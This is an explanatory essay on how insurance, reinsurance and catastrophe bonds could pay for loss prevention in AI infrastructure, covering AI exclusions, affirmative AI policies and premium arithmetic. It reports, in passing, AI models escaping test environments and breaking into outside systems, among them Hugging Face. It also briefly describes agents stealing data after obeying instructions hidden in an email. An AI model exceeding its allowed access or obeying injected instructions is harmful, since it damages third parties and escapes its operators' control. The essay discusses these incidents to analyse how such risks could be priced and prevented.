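# Insurance and risk transfer as a way to pay for prevention in AI infrastructure

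## What insurance does and why prevention is underfunded

Insurance is a contract in which an insurer takes a fixed payment now and promises to cover another party's losses if certain events happen. It is the most common form of risk transfer, which means paying someone else to bear a possible loss. Insurers pass some of their own risk to other insurers, and both insurers and large companies can sell risk to investors as a bond. Whoever takes on a risk loses money when the loss happens, and so has a reason to pay for loss prevention, which is work done beforehand to make a loss less likely or smaller.

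AI infrastructure has three layers. The bottom layer is data centres, the buildings that house the servers on which companies train and run AI models. Standard preventive measures there include fire detectors, fire suppression systems, and walls that stop a fire from spreading between rooms.

Above them are the cloud and model providers, which rent out computing power or build models and sell access to them. Before testing how well a model can carry out a mock cyberattack, a model provider can take the cheap precaution of confirming that the test environment has no route to the open internet. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now asks its outside testers to make this check (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models got into real systems after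 a misconfigured test environment left them online. Anthropic judged that proper isolation would have prevented all four.

The top layer consists of AI agents, programs that businesses build on those models to do jobs such as ordering stock or issuing refunds. The obvious precaution is a spending limit, which stops an agent from paying out more than a set sum without human approval.

Thousands of agents may depend on one provider's model, so a single fault can cause losses at many businesses in the same week. Insurers call this accumulation risk, and it worries them because their business works best when losses are independent. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) names shared models as a possible source of cascading failures across industries.

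### The parts of a policy

Suppose a data-centre operator owns $10 million of equipment, and each year there is a 1% chance that a fire destroys all of it. The expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, is $100,000 a year. The operator buys a one-year policy with a deductible (the part of a loss the operator pays before the insurer pays anything) of $1 million and a policy limit (the most the insurer will pay) of $8 million. After a fire, the operator pays the first $1 million, the insurer pays the next $8 million, and the operator pays the last $1 million. The insurer's expected payout is 1% of $8 million, or $80,000 a year.

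The premium, the price of the policy, has to be higher than the expected cost of claims. Unlike a manufacturer, which knows roughly what its product costs to make, an insurer learns what a policy cost only after selling it, and often has no market price to copy. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open actuarial textbook, explains that insurers therefore start from the expected cost and add margins, together called the loading, for the riskiness of the policy, expenses and profit. With a loading of $40,000, the operator pays $120,000 a year for cover that returns $80,000 on average. Buying it can still be sensible, because the company can survive a $120,000 bill but might not survive a $10 million fire.

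The insurer, for its part, may not want $8 million riding on one building. It can buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Under the type that NAIC's *Glossary of Insurance Terms* lists as excess of loss (NAIC is the association of US state insurance regulators), the insurer pays each claim up to a stated amount and the reinsurer pays the rest. If that amount is $5 million, the fire splits like this:

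| | Share of a $10 million fire | Expected loss per year, 1% chance of fire | Expected loss per year, 0.5% chance of fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | $2 million | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Insurer | $5 million | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Reinsurer | $3 million | $30,000 | $15,000 |

Better fire protection that halves the chance of a fire saves $50,000 a year in expected losses, but the operator who would have to buy it keeps only $10,000 of that if the premium doesn't change. If the equipment costs $30,000 a year, it is worth buying for an operator without insurance but not for one with it. This is moral hazard, the weaker incentive to prevent a loss when someone else bears it. A higher policy limit weakens the incentive further, while a deductible preserves some of it by leaving the operator with part of the loss.

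Insurers also face adverse selection, in which riskier buyers seek cover when insurers cannot distinguish them from safer ones. Suppose one business sets spending limits on its purchasing agents and has expected losses of $20,000 a year, while another sets no limits and has expected losses of $60,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges each $40,000 plus loading. The careful business finds this a poor deal and leaves, so the insurer is left with a premium based on $40,000 and a customer whose expected losses are $60,000. Underwriting, the work of deciding whether to insure a risk, at what price and on what conditions, is largely an attempt to avoid adverse selection.

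The fire policy is first-party cover, which pays for the policyholder's own losses. Business interruption cover, which replaces income lost after property damage, is also first-party. Liability cover, or third-party cover, pays what the policyholder legally owes to other people. If a model under test breaks into a stranger's database, liability cover is the only kind that might pay the stranger's claim.

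Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects moral hazard to be stronger in liability cover. A company that suffers an accident itself is hurt in ways that no insurance payment makes good, and it keeps some reason to be careful on that account. When the victim is a stranger, that reason is missing. (Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in the business of AI insurance, though the research came before the job.)

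Liability policies also tend to have two limits. The per-claim limit caps what the insurer pays for one underlying error, however many people sue over it. In Trout's example, if a technology company with a $5 million per-claim limit has a data breach that leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer owes at most $5 million for all 50. The aggregate limit caps everything the insurer pays during the policy period. Both limits matter for prevention because an insurer has no money at stake in harm above them.

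### Why firms spend too little

In the economists' ideal case, a firm keeps adding precautions until the next one would cost more than the harm it prevents. Real firms often stop sooner, and the plainest reason is that much of the harm falls on someone else. Tomei and colleagues express the value of an AI project to the firm behind it as

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the expected financial return, σ(X) measures how widely that return could vary, and λ is how strongly the firm dislikes the variation. Harm to outsiders appears nowhere in this sum unless somebody sends the firm a bill. Liability law exists to send it, and insurers end up paying most of it: around 90% of all payments to victims of civil wrongs, by an estimate that Trout cites.

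How far a firm underspends on prevention depends on who the victims are. Customers can go elsewhere, so a model provider already has a commercial reason to fix the faults they notice, such as invented facts in a chatbot's answers. People who never bought anything from the provider can't take their business away. Trout concludes that insurers could add the most value where accidents are rare, severe and harmful to third parties, and little where they are small, frequent and visible to customers. Fire protection and spending limits mostly protect the firm that pays for them. The isolation check protects third parties, so it is the most likely of these measures to be underfunded, even though it costs the least.

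A lawsuit can't recover more than a firm has. Suppose a company has $50 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million in damage. The expected harm to others is $5 million a year, but the company can lose at most $50 million, so its own expected loss is only $500,000 a year. A firm that can't pay for all the damage it may cause is called judgment-proof, and it has too little incentive to prevent that damage.

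The simple model leaves out the future profits that owners lose when a firm fails. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose work Trout discusses, show that the prospect of this loss can push care back up, even past the efficient level, in a firm whose main fear is being ruined by lawsuits. If the main fear is poor sales, care falls below the level the simple model predicts. An AI start-up that is rapidly spending investors' money to compete for customers looks much more like the second kind of firm.

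Whether the largest AI developers are judgment-proof is disputed. Trout took $20 billion as about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, and asked which developers could survive a loss of that size. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while several start-ups might well have failed. Trout used to treat judgment-proof firms as the industry's main problem, as the legal scholar Gabriel Weil does, but now considers other causes at least as important.

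One of those is that whoever pays for safety research can't keep the benefits to themselves. A better method for controlling agents soon helps rivals who spent nothing on it. The developer pays up front, and the more firms share the market, the fewer sales each has to recover the cost. Firms also share a reputation. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American plant owners came to see themselves as "hostages of each other", since one operator's failure had turned the public and regulators against all of them. Direct evidence of underspending on AI safety is weaker than the theory. Trout relies partly on a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority or much more, which measures opinion rather than spending.

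Governments also weaken the incentive to prevent disasters, because they can't credibly promise to let an industry collapse if the economy depends on it, or to leave the victims of a disaster without help. Firms that expect this help have less reason to invest in prevention, an effect that economists call charity hazard. Like bailouts, emergency crews, relief payments to victims and cheap loans all move costs from the firm to the taxpayer. This argument is in tension with the one about reputation, as Trout acknowledges, because to the extent that a government responds to a catastrophe by clamping down on AI companies, it is not rescuing them.

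Overconfidence is another reason prevention is underfunded. Young organisations tend to neglect rare disasters, and Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, suspects that the company most willing to race ahead also underestimates the danger most.

### How risk transfer can pay for prevention

An insurer can help only where its incentives are better than the firm's, which is sometimes the case. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next to it. Its owner has little reason to consider that benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole street gains from all of it. Similarly, an insurer of several competing AI companies has no stake in which one wins.

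In that article, Trout was answering Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that make firms safer. Much of the disagreement is about whether insurers can see how careful a firm is, and whether they find it cheaper to reduce harm or to reduce liability. Insurers can reduce liability without reducing harm, and Trout concedes that some cyber insurers have supplied lawyers who kept the findings of an investigation from the company that needed to learn from them.

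Where the incentives do line up, the money can reach prevention by three routes. The most familiar is a lower premium after the policyholder buys a safeguard. The savings can cover the safeguard's cost if the insurer passes on enough of the fall in expected loss. Tomei and colleagues describe owners of commercial buildings who faced steep premium increases, put on new roofs and made other improvements, and got better rates. However, policies of this kind usually run for six months or a year, and at renewal the insurer can set a new price or decline the business altogether. The policyholder therefore can't be sure of the discount beyond the current policy, even though a safeguard such as a fire suppression system may last fifteen years.

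Insurers can also pay for services and research. Equipment breakdown cover, as NAIC defines it, includes inspection of the equipment, so part of the premium pays for finding faults before they cause claims. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, cites two examples of research funded by insurers. (Dattani and Kvist founded the company where Trout works.) American insurers funded Underwriters' Laboratories to study electrical hazards and certify products, and in 1959 insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well cars protect people in a crash. But research is as hard for an insurer to keep to itself as it is for an AI developer. An insurer with a tenth of the market that pays for a whole study collects only roughly a tenth of the savings. Trout accepts that insurers seldom cooperate as the car insurers did.

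The remaining route is to set money aside for prevention in the financing contract. A catastrophe bond pays its buyers a high yield, but they lose some or all of their money if a disaster meets the contract's condition for a payout, called the trigger. The contract can also require the sponsor, the company buying the protection, to pay a fixed sum into a fund for named safety work. On a $100 million bond, a 1% contribution would put $1 million into fire protection before any fire, without waiting for an insurer to offer a discount. Either the sponsor bears that cost through higher payments or the investors bear it through a lower yield, which they will accept only if they believe the work makes the disaster less likely.

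## Which AI losses insurers cover, exclude or leave unclear

An insurer has a reason to fund prevention only for losses it would have to pay. At the end of 2026, it is often hard to tell which AI losses those are. Many liability and cyber policies don't mention AI at all. Since January, American insurers have had standard wording for taking it out, while a few specialists sell policies that expressly put it in. (Fire at a data centre falls under property insurance, a separate market.)

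### Silent cover

Suppose a company's chatbot gives a customer bad advice, and the customer loses money and sues. The company probably has an errors and omissions policy, which covers professional mistakes. If the wording neither includes nor excludes AI, the insurer may have to pay, which is known as silent cover. The insurer Chubb tells buyers to expect this. Its *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* says that a chatbot leaking personal information is still a privacy incident, and that invented advice may still be an errors and omissions loss.

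Which policy pays depends less on the technology than on how the victim's lawyers frame the claim. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, sorts the likely cases. A claim about defective software goes to technology errors and omissions cover, and a claim about a biased hiring tool goes to employment practices cover. If an employee pastes customers' data into a chatbot, the cyber policy may respond. Fenwick considers cyber the steadiest source of AI cover for now, but even there a single definition can matter. A policy that defines "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover what a rogue agent does, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. (CSIS is a Washington think tank.)

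Silent cover gives insurers a stake in AI safety, but they rarely act on it. Respondents to a mid-2025 survey of 144 Lloyd's of London market participants, quoted by CSIS, reported that underwriters collect little data on how their customers use AI. An insurer that doesn't know whether a customer's purchasing agents have spending limits can't reward the customer for setting them. A July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover that nobody had priced. AIUC sells explicit AI cover and so benefits from a high estimate, though the Lloyd's survey also suggests that much AI risk goes unpriced.

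### The spread of exclusions

Most American insurers build their policies on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. In July 2025, ISO published optional exclusions for generative AI, effective January 2026. The broadest, form CG 40 47, applies to commercial general liability, the basic policy that pays when a business injures people or damages their property. It removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. Form CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. Form CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from the part of the policy that covers products and finished work.

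An exclusion for claims "arising out of" AI use requires only a loose connection between the claim and the AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for one cost estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply.

Some insurers have gone further than ISO. W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would let the insurer refuse a claim just because the plaintiff alleged that AI was involved. The *Financial Times* reported that insurers are also capping AI losses within cyber policies. In July 2026, Verisk confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

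Several figures describe how widely exclusions have spread, but they measure different things. The best known is an approval rate of more than 80%, which *The Information* reported on 23 April 2026 and which both CSIS and PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* repeat. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the Big "I", an American association of insurance agents, gives a much lower rate from Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurers' filings. Rosanes reports a count by Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors.

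| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| More than 60 | Insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026 | CSIS; original source unclear |
| More than 80% approved | Requests by subsidiaries of large insurers | *The Information* |
| Over 41% approved, under 1% refused | Filings from January to 21 April 2026 | Insuraviews |
| 4,078, of which 2,369 in force | State-level records of exclusions up to 31 July 2026 | Trades Coverage |

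The two approval rates conflict less than they seem to. By Insuraviews' count, regulators had approved 41% of filings and refused under 1%, so most of the others were presumably still pending. On either count, regulators rarely refuse a filing, and when they do, it is usually because the wording is too broad or doesn't define generative AI properly. The Trades Coverage total is large partly because an insurer that files in forty states creates at least forty records.

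These figures don't show how many policies contain an exclusion. An insurer may file a form only to keep the option, and AIG, which has filed one, has no current plans to use it. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO exclusions, didn't know how many insurers had adopted them when asked in July. Insurers also have a commercial reason not to use exclusions, since a policy that excludes something every office now uses is harder to sell. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

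In the Insuraviews data, about 40% of the generative AI exclusions insurers filed were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after an ordinary policy has reached its limit, and so only for large accidents. Trout expects insurers to add the most value where accidents are rare and severe, but the insurers that sell these policies are moving first to exclude generative AI losses.

### Policies written for AI

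Affirmative cover, which expressly includes AI losses, is still a small market. According to *The Information*, limits run from $2 million to $50 million, and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year.

The oldest product is aiSure, which the reinsurer Munich Re has sold since 2018. It covers companies that guarantee their customers a certain level of performance from an AI system. Munich Re and the buyer agree on a measure, such as an error rate, and the policy pays if the system performs worse than guaranteed. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Munich Re limits its exposure: the premium rises with use, each guarantee has its own limit, and the buyer keeps reporting results. That reporting lets Munich Re notice a failing system before many claims come in. Munich Re itself evaluated one of the systems,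 a tool for screening mortgages.

AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover for failures of AI agents, including invented facts, leaked data and intellectual property infringement. It makes the most explicit demand of its customers by linking the policy to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. The voice-generation company ElevenLabs is one policyholder.

Armilla entered the market in April 2025 with liability cover for AI systems that underperform, give false answers or break regulations. It raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. That month, Testudo began selling a policy to medium and large businesses that use generative AI, covering lawsuits brought during the policy period. In June 2026, CFC added explicit AI cover to seven existing product lines, so its customers don't need a separate AI policy.

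Armilla, AIUC and Testudo are managing general agents, firms that design and sell policies while other insurers carry the risk. Armilla's backers include Chaucer and Axis Capital. If an agent checks a buyer's safeguards carelessly, its backers therefore lose more than it does. The agent still needs to keep its backers, who can withdraw if claims are high.

Established insurers have also started to attach conditions. Beazley's underwriters ask set questions about how a customer governs its AI, and cover depends on the answers. AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber policy in October 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models. This excludes most businesses, which use a service such as ChatGPT instead. According to CSIS, the restriction reflects what an underwriter can verify, since a company that built its model can show where the training data came from and how it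 tested the result, while a company using someone else's model can't.

### Fifty-five threats and twenty-six products

The most detailed study of this market, by Leung and colleagues (May 2026), lists 55 AI threats, mostly from security catalogues, and 26 insurance items: 14 affirmative products, six older types of policy, and six exclusions or groups of exclusions. For each of the 1,430 pairs, three people independently judged whether the threat was expressly covered, silently covered, excluded or not addressed, then settled disagreements by discussion. The study sorts the threats into four tiers.

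| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Expressly insured | Invented facts; copyright infringement; model drift, in which a system gets worse as the world departs from its training data |
| Silent | Attacks that run up a company's computing bill; models of unknown origin |
| Actively excluded | AI-written specifications and drawings by architects and engineers |
| Outside ordinary private insurance | Failure of a model that thousands of companies use; knowingly false claims about a company's AI |

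The last tier also includes agents that can read private data, receive content from strangers and send messages out. A stranger can steal the data by hiding instructions in an email that tell the agent to send it to them. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this theft. An insurer might reward that precaution, but none of the 26 items expressly covers or excludes agents with all three abilities. Leung and colleagues found no sign that insurers price this combination directly, and they want underwriters to examine it before offering cover. The shared-model failure is an accumulation risk, and no product in the study covers the combined losses of many insurers' customers.

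About two-thirds of the combinations had no public position. Of the 461 that did, 52.7% were expressly covered, 27.5% silent and 19.7% excluded. The study relies on public statements, so a product page that mentions "hallucination" counts as cover for it, whatever the contract contains. Leung and colleagues therefore call the result an upper bound, and it does not show that insurers cover more than half of AI risk.

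The study also applies a stricter test to exclusions than to cover. It counts AIUC's product as covering 44 of the 55 threats but the ISO exclusions as applying to only three, although it warns practitioners to expect them to apply more widely. A start-up's policy also counts as much in the total as a form that any American insurer can adopt.

An older analysis by the insurance broker Aon, which the Geneva Association (the insurance industry's think tank) adapted in October 2025, found nearly the opposite. Aon checked 14 kinds of AI risk against eight ordinary types of corporate insurance. Cover was available in 13 of the 112 combinations, limited in nine and excluded in 90. Both studies can be right if most of the explicit cover is in specialist products that few companies have bought.

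Insurers also do not seem to cover threats in proportion to the harm they cause. A companion paper to the 2026 study compared the same threats with 3,054 public AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, which had caused none of the recorded incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent kind of recent incident. Gradual drift may not make the news, so its absence from the record is weak evidence that it is harmless. Still, insurers appear to have started with the losses they could define in a contract, which are not necessarily the ones where prevention would help most.

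### What the leading developers can buy

The companies that build AI models can't buy nearly enough insurance to cover what they might owe. People familiar with OpenAI's policy told the *Financial Times* in October 2025 that the company had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through Aon. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, to settle a single copyright case, and CSIS describes the money as coming from Anthropic's own balance sheet. OpenAI's reported limit is 1.5% of the $20 billion that Trout took as the commercial market's ceiling for one company.

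Both developers have reportedly considered a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns and uses to insure itself. A captive can set aside money for a bad year and buy reinsurance. Without reinsurance, the developer bears the whole loss. This avoids moral hazard, but it also means no outsider has a financial reason to inspect the developer's safeguards.

The developers pass much of the remaining risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and Anthropic's are comparable. A business that pays $200,000 a year for a model and loses $5 million through its errors could recover at most $200,000 from the developer. As an exception, the big developers agree to protect their customers against intellectual property claims. For most other harm, including injury, discrimination and defamation, the business that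 deployed the model pays, or its insurer does. That insurer can ask the business to limit an agent's spending, but it has no contract with the developer through which to ask for a safer model.

### How liability law creates demand

Businesses buy liability cover because they expect to be liable, and the growing number of AI lawsuits gives them more reason to expect it. The cumulative number of American lawsuits involving generative AI rose 978% between 2021 and 2025, though from a small base, according to Testudo, which sells cover against such lawsuits. Wolfe Research, an investment research firm, estimated that consumers brought about 800 AI-related suits against American businesses in 2025, up 140% in a year. Demand also comes from customers, many of whom require suppliers to show proof of insurance. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than 90% wanted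 cover for AI threats and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it, though their answers didn't commit them to buying it.

A contract can't cap what a developer owes to someone who didn't sign it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no contract with OpenAI. Hugging Face asked for a full log of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the dispute. If courts make developers pay for accidents like this one, developers will want cover, and their insurers will want to know how the test environments are isolated. Without that liability, developers have little reason to buy cover and insurers have little reason to ask about isolation.

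European law is due to become somewhat stricter on 9 December 2026, when the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends the definition of a product to software and AI systems. Under product liability, an injured person has to show that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that the maker was negligent. The effect of the change is uncertain. The original directive of 1985 produced few cases, and the law professor Andrea Bertolini argues that the revision keeps the limitations that made the original ineffective. The European Commission has also withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability, which leaves many claims to national law.

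### Withdrawal or preparation

CSIS sees the exclusions as regulation "by withdrawal". An insurer could require certain safeguards as a condition of cover, but an insurer that excludes AI sets no such requirements and doesn't benefit when the customer's agents become safer.

An excluded loss falls on the business, which then keeps the whole benefit of preventing it, like the data-centre operator without fire insurance. Exclusions therefore weaken prevention most where the business couldn't pay for the harm anyway, or where it knows less about safety than an insurer would. They also leave victims with nobody to collect from if the business fails.

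Exclusions may lead to better policies. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares them with the treatment of cyber risk twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary policies were paying for hacking, excluded it, and sold dedicated cover instead. Lam argues that without exclusions some underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". A company whose existing policies may already cover AI at no extra charge is also unlikely to pay for a second policy, especially one that comes with an audit.

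An exclusion could reward prevention if insurers restored the cover for customers who met a standard. The presenters from Insuraviews expect some insurers to do this for AI use that customers disclose and can have audited. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, similarly recommends that insurers make full cover conditional on sound risk management.

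So far, there is more evidence of insurers withdrawing AI cover than replacing it. Businesses could already buy separate cyber policies when ISO excluded cyber losses, but Trades Coverage found no equivalent for contractors who lose AI cover, at least among policies that go through state regulators' ordinary approval process. The cyber market also took about twenty years to mature, and Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that even then its insurers competed more on price and breadth of cover than on security. Still, losing silent cover means losing little prevention, because insurers did little to prevent losses under it. AIUC's audit and Munich Re's performance reports are early examples of what could replace it, though AIUC's cover stops at $50 million, which would leave an insurer with no stake in the other 90% of a $500 million accident.

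## How a lower premium can pay for a safeguard

An insurer that covers AI losses can charge less to a customer who guards against them. Suppose a model provider tests how well its models can hack, and each year there is a 2% chance that a model gets out of the test environment and does $50 million of damage to other companies. A liability policy covers the whole sum. For a one-off $1.2 million, the provider could move its tests to a separate network with no link to the internet, which would cut the chance to 1%. (Some risk remains because staff could still connect the network by mistake.)

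Let L be the loss, p its annual probability and m the loading, as a fraction of expected loss. The annual premium is

(1 + m)pL

With m at 0.4, the provider pays 1.4 × 0.02 × $50 million, or $1.4 million a year. If the insurer can see the safeguard and prices it fully, cutting the probability by d saves the provider

(1 + m)dL

a year. In this case that is 1.4 × 0.01 × $50 million, or $700,000. Ignoring interest, the provider saves $2.1 million over three years on an outlay of $1.2 million. Over one year, it is $500,000 short.

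Only $500,000 of the annual discount comes from lower expected losses. The other $200,000 comes from lower loading, and the insurer may not pass all of it on, since the cost of writing a policy doesn't halve when the risk does. If the loading stays the same in dollars, the network takes 2.4 years to pay for itself. It takes more than three years if the insurer passes on less than 57% of the full discount.

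The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker called spending of this kind self-protection. In their 1972 model, which the blog Healthcare Economist summarises, the probability of a loss, p(e), falls as the effort e rises. They used the term self-insurance for measures that make a loss smaller. The discount formula applies to both in the same way. At the original 2% chance of a loss, halving the damage to $25 million would also save $700,000 a year.

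Ehrlich and Becker showed that insurance can increase self-protection if its price falls as the policyholder does more to prevent losses, as it does in this example. An uninsured provider that could afford the damage would save $500,000 a year in expected losses by building the network, while the insured provider saves up to $700,000. By contrast, the data-centre operator, whose premium did not change, kept only a fifth of the benefit of its fire protection.

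### What the insurer can see

If the insurer can't tell whether the provider has built the network, the premium stays at $1.4 million either way. The policy pays for all the damage, so the provider has no financial reason to spend the $1.2 million. According to the economists Arnott and Stiglitz, an insurer that observes only the accident can do no better than insure against it, and its customers will normally take less care than society would want.

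Much of the theory therefore depends on whether the insurer can observe the care a policyholder takes. *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) analysed observed and unobserved care separately, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives a rough guide to which kinds of care insurers can observe. They can often verify a safety device cheaply, but have more trouble verifying behaviour, such as how well a power company trains the operators of its nuclear plant. The separate test network involves both, because an inspector can confirm that it exists but not that nobody will later connect it to another network.

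The insurer also needs a value for d, which it can't get just from seeing the network. Flo and Rudolf, two would-be founders who spent a month planning an AI insurance company, wanted to offer lower premiums for safer practice. They interviewed 15 people in the insurance industry and 20 potential customers, and found that insurers treat a history of claims as the best evidence of risk, but AI products had hardly any claims history. They gave up because they hadn't found a reinsurer, which normally takes a new insurance company six months to two years.

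Parra and Winter (2023) survey the theory in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* and show when an insurer can skip the inspection and instead reward customers who have no accidents. If the insurer already knows what type of customer it has, it learns nothing from accidents, and they don't affect later premiums. If it doesn't know, a year without an accident is evidence that the customer is a safer type, so the prospect of a lower premium encourages care.

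For rare accidents, though, evidence builds up very slowly. Suppose the insurer thinks the provider's annual risk is equally likely to be 1% or 2%, and charges $1.05 million based on the average of 1.5%. The chance of ten years without an accident is 90% at the lower risk and 82% at the higher one, so a clean decade raises the insurer's confidence in the lower risk only from 50% to about 53%. The premium should then fall by about $18,000, whereas an inspection that established at the outset that the risk was 1% would cut it by $350,000.

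### When the harm exceeds the policy limit

If the same accident did $500 million of damage and the policy limit stayed at $50 million, halving the chance of the accident would be worth $5 million a year to society. The discount would still be $700,000, because the insurer's expected payout would fall by the same amount as before. If a safeguard with the same effect cost $3 million a year, society would gain from it, but the discount would cover less than a quarter of the price.

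A larger policy would close the gap. At the same loading, $500 million of cover would bring a discount of $7 million a year. But the policy would also cost $14 million a year, and a provider with $50 million in assets has little reason to pay that, because nine-tenths of the cover would be for damages it could not pay anyway. Shavell gives the example of an injurer who has $30,000 and might owe $100,000. Seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would go towards liability that the injurer would otherwise escape.

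In Shavell's model, an injurer with assets below a critical level buys no insurance, even if it dislikes risk. If insurers can observe its care, an injurer with assets above that level buys full cover and takes the efficient amount of care. No injurer buys a policy that would still leave it bankrupt after the accident, since such a policy does it no good. By that logic, $50 million of cover is worthless to a provider with $50 million in assets and a possible $500 million bill. In practice, firms do buy policies too small for their worst case, because accidents vary in size and customers often demand proof of insurance.

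If a firm of this kind holds insurance, the discount can greatly strengthen its incentive to take care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers a person with $100,000 who might cause $1 million of harm. Without insurance, lowering the chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $100 to that person. With $500,000 of cover priced according to care, it also saves $500 in premiums. If the insurer can't observe care, that saving disappears and the original incentive weakens too, partly because the premium leaves the person with less to lose (for example, $90,000 after a $10,000 premium).

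The figures so far assume strict liability, under which the provider pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. If courts regard the separate network as the required standard of care, building it removes all of the provider's liability, even though a 1% chance of an accident remains. For the provider with $50 million in assets, that is worth $1 million a year instead of $500,000. In the simplest version of Shavell's model, no firm needs liability insurance under a negligence rule, because careful firms are never liable. In practice, firms buy it partly because they can't be sure what a court will decide.

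### One-year policies and lasting safeguards

The network would pay for itself in the second year, but the provider's premium is fixed for only the first. If the insurer drops the discount at renewal, a competitor may offer it, provided the competitor can also inspect the network. The greater danger is that all insurers stop offering coverage at the same time. Parra and Winter describe liability insurance for large risks as unreliable, with periods when it becomes very expensive or unavailable.

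If a provider lost its cover but could pay for a $50 million accident itself, the network would still save it $500,000 a year in expected losses. A provider that couldn't pay would lose most of that value along with the discount.

A three-year policy with a fixed price would solve the problem for the customer. The insurer would want a higher loading for the longer commitment, but the loading could rise from 0.4 to 1.0 before skipping the network and paying $1.4 million a year became just as good for the provider. Yet Parra and Winter report that long contracts are very rare, and in the simplest theory they have no advantage over a series of one-year policies if the insurer and the customer can borrow at the same rate.

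Two exceptions matter for safeguards. One is precautions with lasting effects, such as maintenance and investment in safety. The other is an insurer with better access to capital than its customer, which may well be true of a large insurer and a start-up. Parra and Winter also discuss a model by Biais and colleagues of a firm with limited liability and a risk of large, infrequent losses. In that model, the best long-term contract may pay the firm a rebate after a long enough period without an accident. After an accident, payments to the firm and new investment in its project stop.

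But a long contract at a fixed price appeals most to customers who expect their premiums to rise, and those tend to be the riskier ones. AI adds another difficulty, because an insurer that fixes its price for three years is also covering models that the provider hasn't yet built.

A loan could bridge the gap instead. If the provider borrowed the $1.2 million for three years at 8%, it would repay about $466,000 a year, which a $700,000 discount would cover. But if the provider lost the discount after a year, it would still owe more than $930,000, and the lender couldn't recover much by seizing a custom-built test network. If the insurer made the loan, it would have a reason to keep offering the discount, but it would lose twice if the provider failed.

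### Conditions and deductibles

An insurer can also refuse to sell the policy unless the customer has the safeguard. This gives a stronger incentive than a discount, because the customer stands to lose the whole policy. The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics describes a fire insurer that checks the alarm and sprinklers before granting cover, but adds that some information stays hidden however careful the inspection. If a condition applies after the sale, victims may go unpaid when the insurer refuses a claim because, for example, staff connected the test network to the internet. A customer who dislikes a condition can also look for a less demanding insurer.

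An insurer may also ask for less care than society would want. Trout argues that insurers are unlikely to reward precautions far above what the law requires, because they care only about the costs they have to cover. Insurers take a legal risk when they give serious safety advice, since courts can hold them liable for help they undertake to provide.

Deductibles work even when the insurer sees nothing, but they would need to be very large. With the original $50 million accident, no discount and a $1 million deductible, the network would save the provider only $10,000 a year. For the provider to recover $1.2 million over three years, the deductible would have to be $40 million, leaving only $10 million of insurance. The law professors Abraham and Schwarcz say that a deductible is the absence of insurance. Trout thinks this goes too far, because even small deductibles can change behaviour more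 than one would expect from the arithmetic.

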